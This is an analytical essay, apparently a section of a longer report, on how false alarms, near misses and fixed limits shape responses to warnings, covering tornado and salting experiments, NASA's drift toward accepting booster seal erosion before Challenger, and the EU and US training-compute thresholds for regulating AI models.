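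A computer program advised most of the students, and the researchers varied how readily it recommended salt. Some students also saw the probability of freezing. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), the dissertation the paper is based on, gives the full results for 354 students. A compliance score of 1 means that students' decisions matched the advice no more often than those of a group that received no advice.

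| Chance of freezing at which the program advised salt | Times it advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights it missed | Compliance with advice alone | Compliance with advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Nine more false alarms than at the sensible 20 percent setting reduced compliance from 1.16 to 1.05, averaged over students who were and weren't given the probability. But removing eleven false alarms by raising the threshold from 20 to 30 percent made no significant difference to compliance, trust or the quality of decisions, although Roulston and Smith had proposed such an increase to keep people listening. At 40 percent, the program missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and compliance dropped again.

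This cry-wolf effect is real but modest. The researchers described false alarms as a "subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). Some of the students' disregard for the advice may have been sensible, because the program set at 10 percent recommended salting on nights when it wasn't worth the money. The students were also playing for small cash prizes, and no lives were at stake.

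Students gave the 40 percent program the highest average trust ratings, but they followed its advice less than advice from the 20 or 30 percent program. This is a reason to be careful about using surveys of trust to predict how people will act.

A later experiment, published by Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel in 2023, compared the effects of false alarms and missed ones. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the study. Online participants received ten seasonal forecasts, one at a time, and decided how many points to spend on protection against an extreme season. They spent less when the forecasts often gave false alarms than when the forecasts were more accurate. When the forecasts tended to miss extreme seasons, participants spent more, whether or not there was a warning, because they no longer believed forecasts of safety.

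A forecaster who issues fewer warnings to avoid false alarms and protect their credibility will miss more events, and those misses also affect behaviour. In this game, they made people more careful, which can mean paying for protection they don't need.

### Stating a probability

The more successful remedy in the salting experiment was telling people the chance of freezing. At the 20 percent setting, adding the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20. It also cut the average expected cost of a decision from $1,050 to $991. The lowest cost anyone could have achieved by following the program was $920, so adding the probability closed almost half the gap.

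It makes sense that giving a probability would help. People who are told that roads will freeze and find them dry in the morning can see that the forecast was wrong, but dry roads don't contradict a forecast of a 30 percent chance. A probability also lets people make different decisions from the same forecast, depending on what they stand to lose by acting or not acting.

Real storms are more confusing than this game because the forecast keeps changing. Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*, gave 489 students 40 simulated storms with seven forecast updates each. At each update a student could shelter, decide not to, or wait. Some saw the usual "watch" and "warning" labels, and others saw colours or a percent chance. Students who saw the percent chance understood the forecasts best, made the best decisions and had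 the most trust in the forecasts. Those who saw colours had the least trust, and they tended to overestimate the likelihood of a tornado or read the colour as a sign of its severity. Most of the students lived in Washington State, where tornadoes are rare, so they had few old habits to overcome.

*The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* (Qin, Joslyn and colleagues, 2023) reports two further experiments, which tested five ways of adding probabilities to a warning map. People understood the likelihood better and trusted the forecast more with probabilities than with only an outline of the warned area, but colours again caused misunderstandings.

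However, probabilities have a drawback that matters most for rare disasters. In earlier versions of the salting game, LeClerc found that people salted too little when the chance of freezing was roughly 17 to 23 percent, even though salt was worth buying on those nights. Students who saw the probability bought salt less often than students who saw only the expected temperature, apparently because they found a one-in-five chance reassuring.

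### What carries over to AI

Tornado warnings are frequent, local and issued by a public agency with no commercial interest in them, whereas AI warnings are rare, usually concern everyone and often come from the company that makes the product. Applying the percentages above to AI would therefore be a mistake, but some of the findings are still useful.

False alarms damage the credibility of warnings less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. Most tornado warnings are false, and many people still take shelter. The southeastern counties where every warning had been false are probably the closest match to AI, where no warning of catastrophe has yet come true. Lim and colleagues found no sign that a worse record of false alarms made people less responsive. But people in those counties know from the news that tornadoes are real and can destroy houses. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe,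 so a sceptic can doubt the danger itself as well as the timing of the warning.

Rarity could either reduce or increase the effect of false alarms. People who hear few warnings have less chance to get tired of them. But they also have fewer cases to judge by, so they can judge all warnings by one well-known failure, as some critics of later AI warnings have done with GPT-2. Tornado research does little to settle the question because most of the people studied had no clear idea how accurate past warnings had been.

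The town of Carnation, Washington, may be a better comparison. It lies below a Seattle-owned dam, and a siren is meant to warn residents if the dam fails. Nautilus reports that the siren gave eight false alarms in four years. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming. One resident, who had expected to die during the first alarm, said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Others drew the opposite lesson, such as the director of the senior centre, who said her staff were better prepared. Lim told Nautilus that the responses of people used to tornado alarms may be a poor guide to how people respond to an unprecedented dam breach.

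Carnation resembles the AI case in that the hazard's owner also controls the alarm, and the people at risk have never experienced the danger. But Carnation's false alarms came from faulty equipment and careless work, not from reasonable forecasts that didn't come true, so residents had good reason to trust the siren less. An AI company whose test shows a dangerous ability is in a different position, provided that the test was a good one and outsiders can check it.

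The biggest difference between tornado warnings and AI warnings is probably that an AI company has a commercial interest in what it warns about. Even though the Weather Service is neutral, some people told Trainor and colleagues that a false alarm meant forecasters had lied to them. An AI company can also be suspected of a publicity stunt, as OpenAI was over GPT-2, so it would probably lose more trust after a false alarm than the Weather Service would, though this is a guess. In the tornado interviews, how people defined a false alarm made no reliable difference to whether they took shelter.

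A household can go to the basement for 40 minutes on its own, but a company or government usually has to decide how to respond to an AI warning, and the response may be very expensive. Officials have staff who can examine the evidence behind a warning, which should make them less dependent on the record of past alarms. But they also have to defend expensive precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. The tornado studies covered households and students, so they can't show which of these factors matters more.

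Stating a probability seems the easiest lesson to adopt. If OpenAI had put the chance of serious misuse of GPT-2 at, say, 5 percent, it would have been telling people to expect an uneventful release. But an AI developer has too few past warnings to check its percentages against, and could choose a number that suits it.

People could also do too little when the stated probability is low, as they did on the roads. If a catastrophe is bad enough, a 5 percent chance may justify holding back a model, yet many people will take 5 percent as permission to go ahead. LeClerc and Joslyn got their best results by giving students the advice and the probability together. A developer could likewise publish its risk estimate with the precaution it recommends, and explain why a risk of that size justifies the precaution.

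## Space shuttle flights: how safe landings made known faults acceptable

NASA had more evidence to examine after a safe space shuttle flight than a household has after a false tornado warning. After most flights, it recovered the two booster rockets from the sea, took them apart, and often found that hot gas had burnt rubber seals it should never have reached. The shuttle kept landing safely, and over about four years NASA came to treat the damage as normal. On 28 January 1986, a booster seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board.

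### The rules NASA started with

Each booster was a stack of steel cases full of solid fuel. At every joint, two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, kept the burning gas in, and putty shielded the rings from the heat. According to the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, NASA and the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected that hot gas would never touch the rings. This was more a design assumption than a formal threshold. It implied a limit of zero erosion (loss of rubber to hot gas) but didn't by itself require NASA to stop flying.

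Some engineers doubted the joint years before the first flight. In a 1977 test, pressure bent it open, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. A 1978 memo from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called a fix "mandatory" to prevent gas leaks and catastrophic failure. Thiokol disagreed with Marshall about how far the joint opened, and they were still arguing about the measurements when Challenger flew.

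NASA also had a written rule, from 1977, that most shuttle systems had to be at least fail-safe, meaning that the shuttle could suffer a failure and still end the mission successfully. In December 1982 Marshall conceded that the second O-ring might not seal once the joint had opened, so a leak past the first could destroy the shuttle. The joint no longer met the rule, and NASA waived the requirement for it in March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two NASA officials told investigators that NASA issued the waiver so that flight could go ahead. The official who signed it denied this and said that people in the program had considered the boosters one of their smallest worries.

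### How the limit grew

Four flights did the most to change what NASA would accept. The Presidential Commission traced each one through the reviews NASA held before the next launch.

| Flight | Launch | What engineers found | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | November 1981 | The first erosion, 0.053 inches deep | Did not discuss it in the next flight's reviews |
| 41-B | February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Accepted erosion of up to 0.090 inches |
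| 51-C | January 1985 | Soot behind first rings, and the first heat damage to a second ring | Called the risk acceptable |
| 51-B | April 1985 | A first ring that had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and a second ring that had lost 0.032 | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |

Thiokol had calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated damage had still sealed, so the margin was about 5 percent. On flight 51-B, gas then removed nearly twice the calculated maximum.

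Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the calculation applied only to rings that sealed, and this one, in a nozzle joint, never had. He believed that the leak test before launch had missed the fault because the putty held the air in, and that testing at a higher pressure would solve this. But the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure in steps, the share of flights with damaged nozzle rings rose from 12 percent to 56 percent and then to 88 percent. NASA and Thiokol knew about this side effect and accepted it because they wanted to be sure that the rings sealed.

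In the Commission's list of flights, two of the first eight that NASA could inspect had some heat or gas damage to a booster seal, compared with twelve of the next fifteen. Mulloy agreed when a commissioner suggested to him that the criteria for flying had loosened as the damage grew.

The launch constraint of July 1985 was the closest thing to a fixed threshold with an action attached. By Marshall's own definition, it should have stayed in force until engineers had solved the problem or had good reason to think it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy, who imposed the constraint, could also waive it, and he waived it for six flights in a row, although nozzle rings eroded on four of them. He told the Commission that a constraint meant presenting the data at the next review and checking that they were still within past experience.

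In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem, which would end the requirement to review it before each flight while work on a repair continued. The Thiokol engineer who had proposed this gave his reason as "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's records listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's last launch. Mulloy said this was a clerical error and that he had still considered the constraint in force, though waived.

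### A safety factor of three

The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, attacked the reasoning behind these decisions. Officials had noted that the erosion on flight 51-C reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that if a bridge's beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was designed for, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The rings were not supposed to erode, so erosion meant that the engineers did not understand the joint.

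He also looked at the formula engineers used to predict erosion. They had fitted it to data without a full physical explanation, and some data points lay at twice the predicted value, so a flight could quite possibly have twice the predicted erosion.

The shuttle's main engines had a similar history. NASA seems to have started with the aviation regulator's practice, which limited an engine to half the running time that two test engines had survived and counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. Cracks then appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA set the limit at the full 1,375 seconds instead of half that. Later it counted only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman accepted that this might be safe if cracks always grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them in time. But NASA had changed the definition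 after finding the cracks, which partly explains why its record showed no failures.

### Why it seemed reasonable

The Presidential Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time", and quoted Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the launch decision for years, rejected that comparison. "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", she writes, as quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. In her account, engineers and managers sincerely believed that the shuttle was safe, because they had analysed the damage and later flights had succeeded.

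Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. Experts find that something has departed from what they expected, judge it acceptable, and use that judgement as the starting point for the next one. *System Effects* describes how the evidence encouraged this. Some of it was mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one without. The two flights before 51-C, for instance, had no seal damage. Other evidence was easy to dismiss as a freak event. Flight 51-C launched after what Thiokol called the worst temperature change in Florida's history, so a repeat seemed unlikely. When damage became frequent, it began to look like a normal part of how the shuttle worked.

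The shuttle was an experimental vehicle, and something unexpected happened to many of its parts on every mission. A rule that grounded it after every surprise would probably have ended the program. NASA stopped flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. It was much worse at handling ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate, partly because its funding depended on keeping to the schedule.

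It happened again with Columbia, which broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003. Insulating foam had hit it during launch. Foam had been coming off for years on flights that landed safely. A few days after the accident, the shuttle program's manager held up a piece of foam, doubted that foam was the cause, and said, "We were comfortable with it." NASA had reformed its procedures after Challenger and started recording every anomaly to track trends. But Vaughan points out that its safety offices were still funded by the programs they were checking.

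### Experiments on near misses

A single organisation's history can't show whether safe outcomes cause people to take more risk, because budgets and deadlines were also pushing NASA to take more. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested the effect of outcomes separately in an experiment. Students and NASA employees and contractors read about a project manager's decisions on a space mission, then rated the manager. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and was saved only by luck in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and both better than the manager whose mission failed, which implies that an organisation that judges managers this way will promote people for being lucky.

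In a second experiment, participants operated a simulated rover whose wheels could break. Two groups saw the same failure data, but one also got a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. The near misses made the choice feel less dangerous, although the calculated risk was the same.

The effect also appears with natural disasters. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that people who knew of earlier near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance. This held for people with a special interest in risk and disasters as well as the general public, so expertise offered little protection. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, reports four more studies and links riskier choices after near misses to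 base-rate neglect, in which people give too much weight to the details of one case and too little to how often similar cases go wrong.

Near misses don't always have this effect, though. A hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city can be evidence that the city is safe or that it was nearly destroyed. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) tested both kinds of near miss with choices about evacuating from a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held for people with different amounts of real experience of the hazards. On PreventionWeb, the researchers call the first kind "resilient", because people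 conclude that the system held, and the second "vulnerable", because they conclude that it almost failed.

Most of these choices were hypothetical, but there is also evidence from real airlines. According to Georgetown University, a study by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that US airlines became safer after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without clear signs of danger.

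What people conclude from an uneventful crossing depends partly on how it is described to them. NASA's reviews described seal erosion as within past experience, which emphasized that the joints had held. The same measurements would have supported a report that gas had got past a seal and that nobody knew why it had stopped there.

### How much should a quiet crossing change?

A quiet crossing, like a quiet year, is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose someone gives even odds to two hypotheses about a threshold. Either crossing it is harmless, or each crossing carries a 10 percent chance of visible harm. A harmless threshold produces a quiet crossing every time, and a dangerous one does so 90 percent of the time. After n quiet crossings, the probability that the threshold is dangerous is

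0.9ⁿ / (0.9ⁿ + 1)

One quiet crossing lowers the probability that the warning is right from 50 percent to about 47 percent. Ten lower it to about 26 percent, and 28 in a row bring it below 5 percent. The chance of visible harm at the next crossing starts at 5 percent and is still about 2.6 percent after ten quiet ones. Someone who dismisses the warning after a single quiet crossing has lowered their estimate by almost 50 percentage points, when the evidence justifies a drop of less than three.

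Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. Shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last launch. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was still 79 percent. After those flights, someone who had initially considered the two estimates equally likely should still have given the engineers' figure a probability of about 44 percent.

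These calculations treat each crossing as uneventful, but most of the later shuttle flights were not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous joint would come back damaged but intact on 40 percent of flights and destroy the shuttle on 10 percent, while a harmless joint would come back with the same damage on 10 percent. Finding this damage after a safe landing is then four times as likely if the joint is dangerous, so it should raise the probability of danger from 50 percent to 80 percent. NASA mistakenly counted such flights as successes.

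The formula also assumes that every crossing carries the same risk. Challenger launched with its joints at about 31 degrees Fahrenheit, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight, so the earlier flights were weak evidence of how its seals would behave. Successive AI models that cross the same threshold are not repeated trials of the same risk either, because later ones are usually more capable.

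### Two readings of Challenger

Critics of fixed thresholds can argue that NASA stopped treating a strict limit as binding as soon as a shuttle exceeded it and landed safely. The best evidence is the limit of zero erosion. NASA did not discuss the first breach at the next flight's reviews, and by 1984 it had raised the limit to 0.090 inches. After that, reviewers mostly asked whether new damage was within past experience, and each safe flight added to that experience. The near-miss experiments strengthen the argument because they show the same drift in people who had no launch schedule to keep.

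On the opposite reading, the limits were right and NASA should have enforced them. The engineers who objected to the joint in the 1970s had identified a real weakness, and erosion was a sign of trouble. The formal rules also failed in a different way from the informal limit. NASA waived the fail-safe requirement in 1983, when it had seen very little erosion, so repeated uneventful crossings can't be the main reason for that waiver. The 1985 launch constraint came after years of safe flights with damage, which suggests that Marshall could still be alarmed. The constraint failed because one manager could waive it on his own. NASA's rules required Marshall to report such constraints to the next level of management, but the managers there apparently never learned of this one.

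The night before the launch, Thiokol at first advised against flying below 53 degrees, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. Its managers then withdrew the advice over their engineers' objections. The officials who made the final decision knew none of this, and the Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have gone ahead had they known all the facts. Data from earlier flights supported a temperature limit. Seals in the joints between booster segments had shown damage on all four flights at 63 degrees or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66 degrees or above. The managers that night compared only the flights with damage, which hid the pattern. If NASA had compared all the flights in 1985 and set a limit then, Thiokol's engineers would not have had to argue for one the night before a launch.

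The second reading seems better supported where NASA had a written rule, and the first where it had only an expectation. But the two overlap, since safe landings probably made the waivers easier to sign. A manager who no longer believes in a danger will treat the rule against it as a formality. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, reports the Commission's view that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous. If Vaughan is right that they sincerely thought otherwise, holding them more strictly responsible would not have helped much, because they would have signed with a clear conscience.

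Telling more senior people would not have been enough either. In August 1985 Marshall and Thiokol gave NASA headquarters a full history of the erosion but said it was safe to keep flying, and headquarters let the flights continue. The Presidential Commission judged that the briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. A rule grounding the shuttle until somebody outside the booster project agreed that the joint was fixed might have worked.

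## Training-compute thresholds: laws tied to an early measure of risk

NASA's limits moved too easily, but a limit written into law can remain in place after the reasons for it have weakened. EU lawmakers agreed in 2023 on a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. By July 2025 France, Germany and some leading experts wanted it revised, but it was still in the AI Act in September 2026. This could be anchoring, or it could just be that laws change slowly.

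Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported the best-known demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations, and then asked for an exact estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among people who saw 65, even though the number on the wheel had nothing to do with the question. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

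A compute threshold isn't a random number, so people who stay close to it may be learning something from it. Keeping an old threshold also doesn't require believing in it. In Tversky and Kahneman's anchoring experiment, people who saw a wheel stop at 10 thought that about 25 percent of African countries were in the UN, and they believed that estimate. Officials can think a legal threshold is badly wrong and still leave it in place because changing it takes time and agreement. A fresh estimate from someone who hasn't seen the old number would help with anchoring, but a deadline would probably help more with legal inertia.

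### What the laws require

| Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10²⁵ operations | The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Rules apply since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023), 10²⁶ operations | The company had to tell the government about the training run, report how it protected the model's weights and share the results of safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
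| California's SB 53, 10²⁶ operations | The developer must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If its annual revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |

None of these laws bans a model for crossing the threshold. The EU presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and classifies it as a systemic risk on that basis. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It can contest the classification with evidence about what the model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict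 access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

The US order had a second, much lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so its drafters evidently didn't think danger depended on compute alone. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025. California adopted the order's main threshold, 10²⁶ operations, later that year.

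For a sense of scale, Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. Reaching 10²⁵ in a week would take about 53,000 of them, and more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. A developer can estimate the total for a typical language model before training starts:

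operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and parts of words in the training text. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked this rule against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre. The rule gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the EU threshold, and a much more detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10²⁵.

### The assumption behind the number

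The argument for regulating by compute is that a language model trained with more compute gets better at predicting the next word, which tends to make it more capable. A more capable model can do more harm, both because criminals can use it and because more people come to rely on it. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. If this is right, dangerous abilities should appear first in the largest training runs, where regulators can anticipate them.

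Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates strongly with next-word prediction, weakly with average performance over many tasks, and not reliably with performance on any individual task. But threat models are usually about individual tasks, such as helping somebody make a pathogen. A compute threshold can identify generally capable models, but it is much worse at identifying those that can do a particular dangerous task.

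Sara Hooker, an AI researcher then at Cohere, criticized compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds are therefore "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her claim that this relationship is changing rapidly has held up well.

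### The same ability for less compute

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train. Better methods and data will let later developers reach the same ability with less. The research group Epoch AI estimated, in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the number of operations needed after t months is

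10²⁶ / 2^(t/8)

After 32 months, the compute needed has halved four times, to about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A new model with the dangerous ability could then stay below the EU threshold. Thirty-two months is also the time between December 2023, when EU lawmakers agreed on the Act, and August 2026, when the Commission's powers to enforce these rules began.

More recent estimates are faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, gives a best guess of a tenfold fall each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The choice of rate makes an enormous difference:

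| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ | Needed after 32 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end) | 40 months | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 2.8-fold (halving every 8 months) | 27 months | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10-fold (best guess) | 12 months | 2.2 × 10²³ |
| 50-fold (high end) | 7 months | 2.9 × 10²¹ |

At the best-guess rate, an ability that only the largest models had would need less training compute than the EU threshold within about a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* proposes a rate even higher than the one in the last row, based on the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute.

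The evidence for all these rates is poor. Published estimates run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and most rely on guesses about how much compute companies used and on benchmarks that developers can train their models to do well on. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three older estimates that agree closely, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months, but these figures don't show how much training after the main run has added.

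The lower rows of the table may also mislead because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, switching from an older design to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. If savings are generally smaller in smaller runs, somebody with a small compute budget won't get the full benefit, and the compute needed for a dangerous ability will fall more slowly as it gets smaller. The EU threshold could therefore be out of date within a year or so without dangerous models becoming trainable on a laptop any time soon.

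Distillation, or training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is a way to catch up using less compute. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of an earlier model called BERT while using 3 percent of the training compute. Somebody still has to train the large model first, so distillation is less of a problem if regulators want to find the first model with an ability than if they want to find every model that has it.

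Developers can also improve a model after the main training run, for example by training it further on worked problems. Heim and Koessler found that this usually took about 1 percent as much compute as the main run, and at most about 14 percent, in the language models they knew of. But it can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore perform like one trained with 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵, and still be well below the threshold whether or not a regulator counted the later training. The EU includes it in its total, but Heim and Koessler would leave it out because it uses little compute, is hard to track and is often done by other companies.

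Training-compute thresholds don't count the computation a model uses when it answers. OpenAI's o1 was an early model that got better results by working on a question for longer, so its ability depends partly on how much computation its users are willing to pay for.

Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds would become useless as an early warning if companies stopped enlarging their base models and concentrated on later training that needs little compute. They saw no sign of this shift. But OpenAI then used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on later training of a smaller model, according to a September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The same analysis included a forecast that training compute would rise again with GPT-6. So size and ability are still linked, but a company can depart from that pattern for a whole generation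 of models.

### Catching too many models

While some capable models stay below the threshold, a growing number of ordinary ones cross it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many will do so. They expected the total computing power available for AI to grow about fourfold a year, estimated how much of it would go to training, and divided that amount between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

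| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

These aren't forecasts of how many models the EU will regulate. Some models will never be on sale there, and image generators may not count as general-purpose. But Kumar and Manning's database covers only notable models, and companies that modify somebody else's model may have duties too. Erben and colleagues also projected the number of models above 10²⁵ for dates up to August 2026, but their range of 25 to 2,007 is too wide to be much use for planning.

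The threshold results in both false alarms and missed risks. A large model from 2023 is still above 10²⁵ FLOP even if its abilities are now unremarkable, while a small recent model can be far more capable and stay below. Raising the threshold would exempt more of the old models but also miss more of the new ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to find the most advanced models of the day should rise, because the largest training runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate they outgrow a fixed number by a factor of ten in about a year and a half. A threshold meant to find every model with some dangerous ability should fall as methods improve. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold. Erben and colleagues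 recommend 10²⁶, and would use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because a regulator has limited staff to examine them. But a model that can help someone build a weapon remains as dangerous when a better model appears, unless society has improved its defences in the meantime.

### A first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk. Their reply to Hooker is that she misdescribes what the threshold does. In their view it should be a first filter that tells regulators which models to look at and makes companies study the risks. The results of that study should then decide which safeguards are necessary. If a law does require precautions on the basis of compute alone, companies should be able to drop them later if they turn out to be unnecessary. Koessler and colleagues likewise leave the decision about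 safeguards mainly to capability thresholds. (Koessler is an author of both papers, and Heim also worked on the study for the Commission, so these aren't independent opinions.)

The filter argument is a good response to the complaint that thresholds catch too many models. Notification and testing are a small burden compared with a catastrophe, so under the cost-loss rule a threshold can be reasonable even if most of the models that cross it are harmless. The right to contest a classification under EU law reduces the burden further. The main limit is the regulator's capacity, because flagging 165 models is of little use if the office can examine only 15.

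Treating the threshold as a first filter is a much weaker reply to the complaint about missed models, because nobody has to run the later tests on a model that the filter lets through. As a backup, the EU allows the Commission to classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, under the European Commission's *Article 51*. But somebody has to notice the model first, and that may happen only after its release, whereas measuring compute was supposed to let regulators know beforehand.

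Heim and Koessler also argue that the alternatives are worse for this job. Tests of a model's abilities track risk better, but nobody can test a model or count its users before it exists. That seems right. They expected gains in efficiency to weaken the threshold gradually, which was reasonable when the compute needed for a given level of performance was usually estimated to halve every eight months. That expectation would be less reassuring if the compute needed is actually falling tenfold a year.

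EU law applies the label "systemic risk" to models that mostly just deserve a closer look, so the label is easy to misread as a prediction of harm. About 30 models had crossed the 10²⁵ threshold by April 2025, and Erben and colleagues think it includes older models that probably pose no such risk. Anyone who misreads the label could count each of these as a false alarm, much as people did with GPT-2 and the phrase "too dangerous to release".

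### Who can change the number

EU lawmakers foresaw that the 10²⁵ threshold would go out of date. Article 51 of the Act (ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to amend it "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission can do this by delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. But the article sets no date for a review and leaves the Commission to judge when a change is necessary.

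In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief member states on its plans to update the threshold (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. An internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026), but in April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). In May the EU amended other parts of the Act, largely to postpone rules that companies weren't ready for (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated version). In September the copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu still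 set the threshold at 10²⁵.

This looks more like inertia than anchoring. Governments and experts said openly that the number was wrong, which people influenced by an anchor don't usually do. The law wasn't too rigid either, since the Commission had the power to act and lawmakers were able to change other parts of the Act. The Commission may have been reluctant to change the rules just as companies were learning to follow them.

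The numbers people propose as replacements are better evidence of anchoring. Erben and colleagues say that nobody clearly knows where the threshold should be, then recommend raising it tenfold to 10²⁶, the number in the revoked US order. Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that this threshold would also soon cover far more than 20 models. This resembles the wheel experiment, in which people moved away from the number they had seen but not far enough. But there could be other reasons for choosing 10²⁶, since powers of ten are convenient, matching an existing law is easier for companies, and Erben and colleagues meant the number only as a first step. Nobody has tested for anchoring by asking experts for a threshold without telling them the current one, and this would be difficult now that they all know it.

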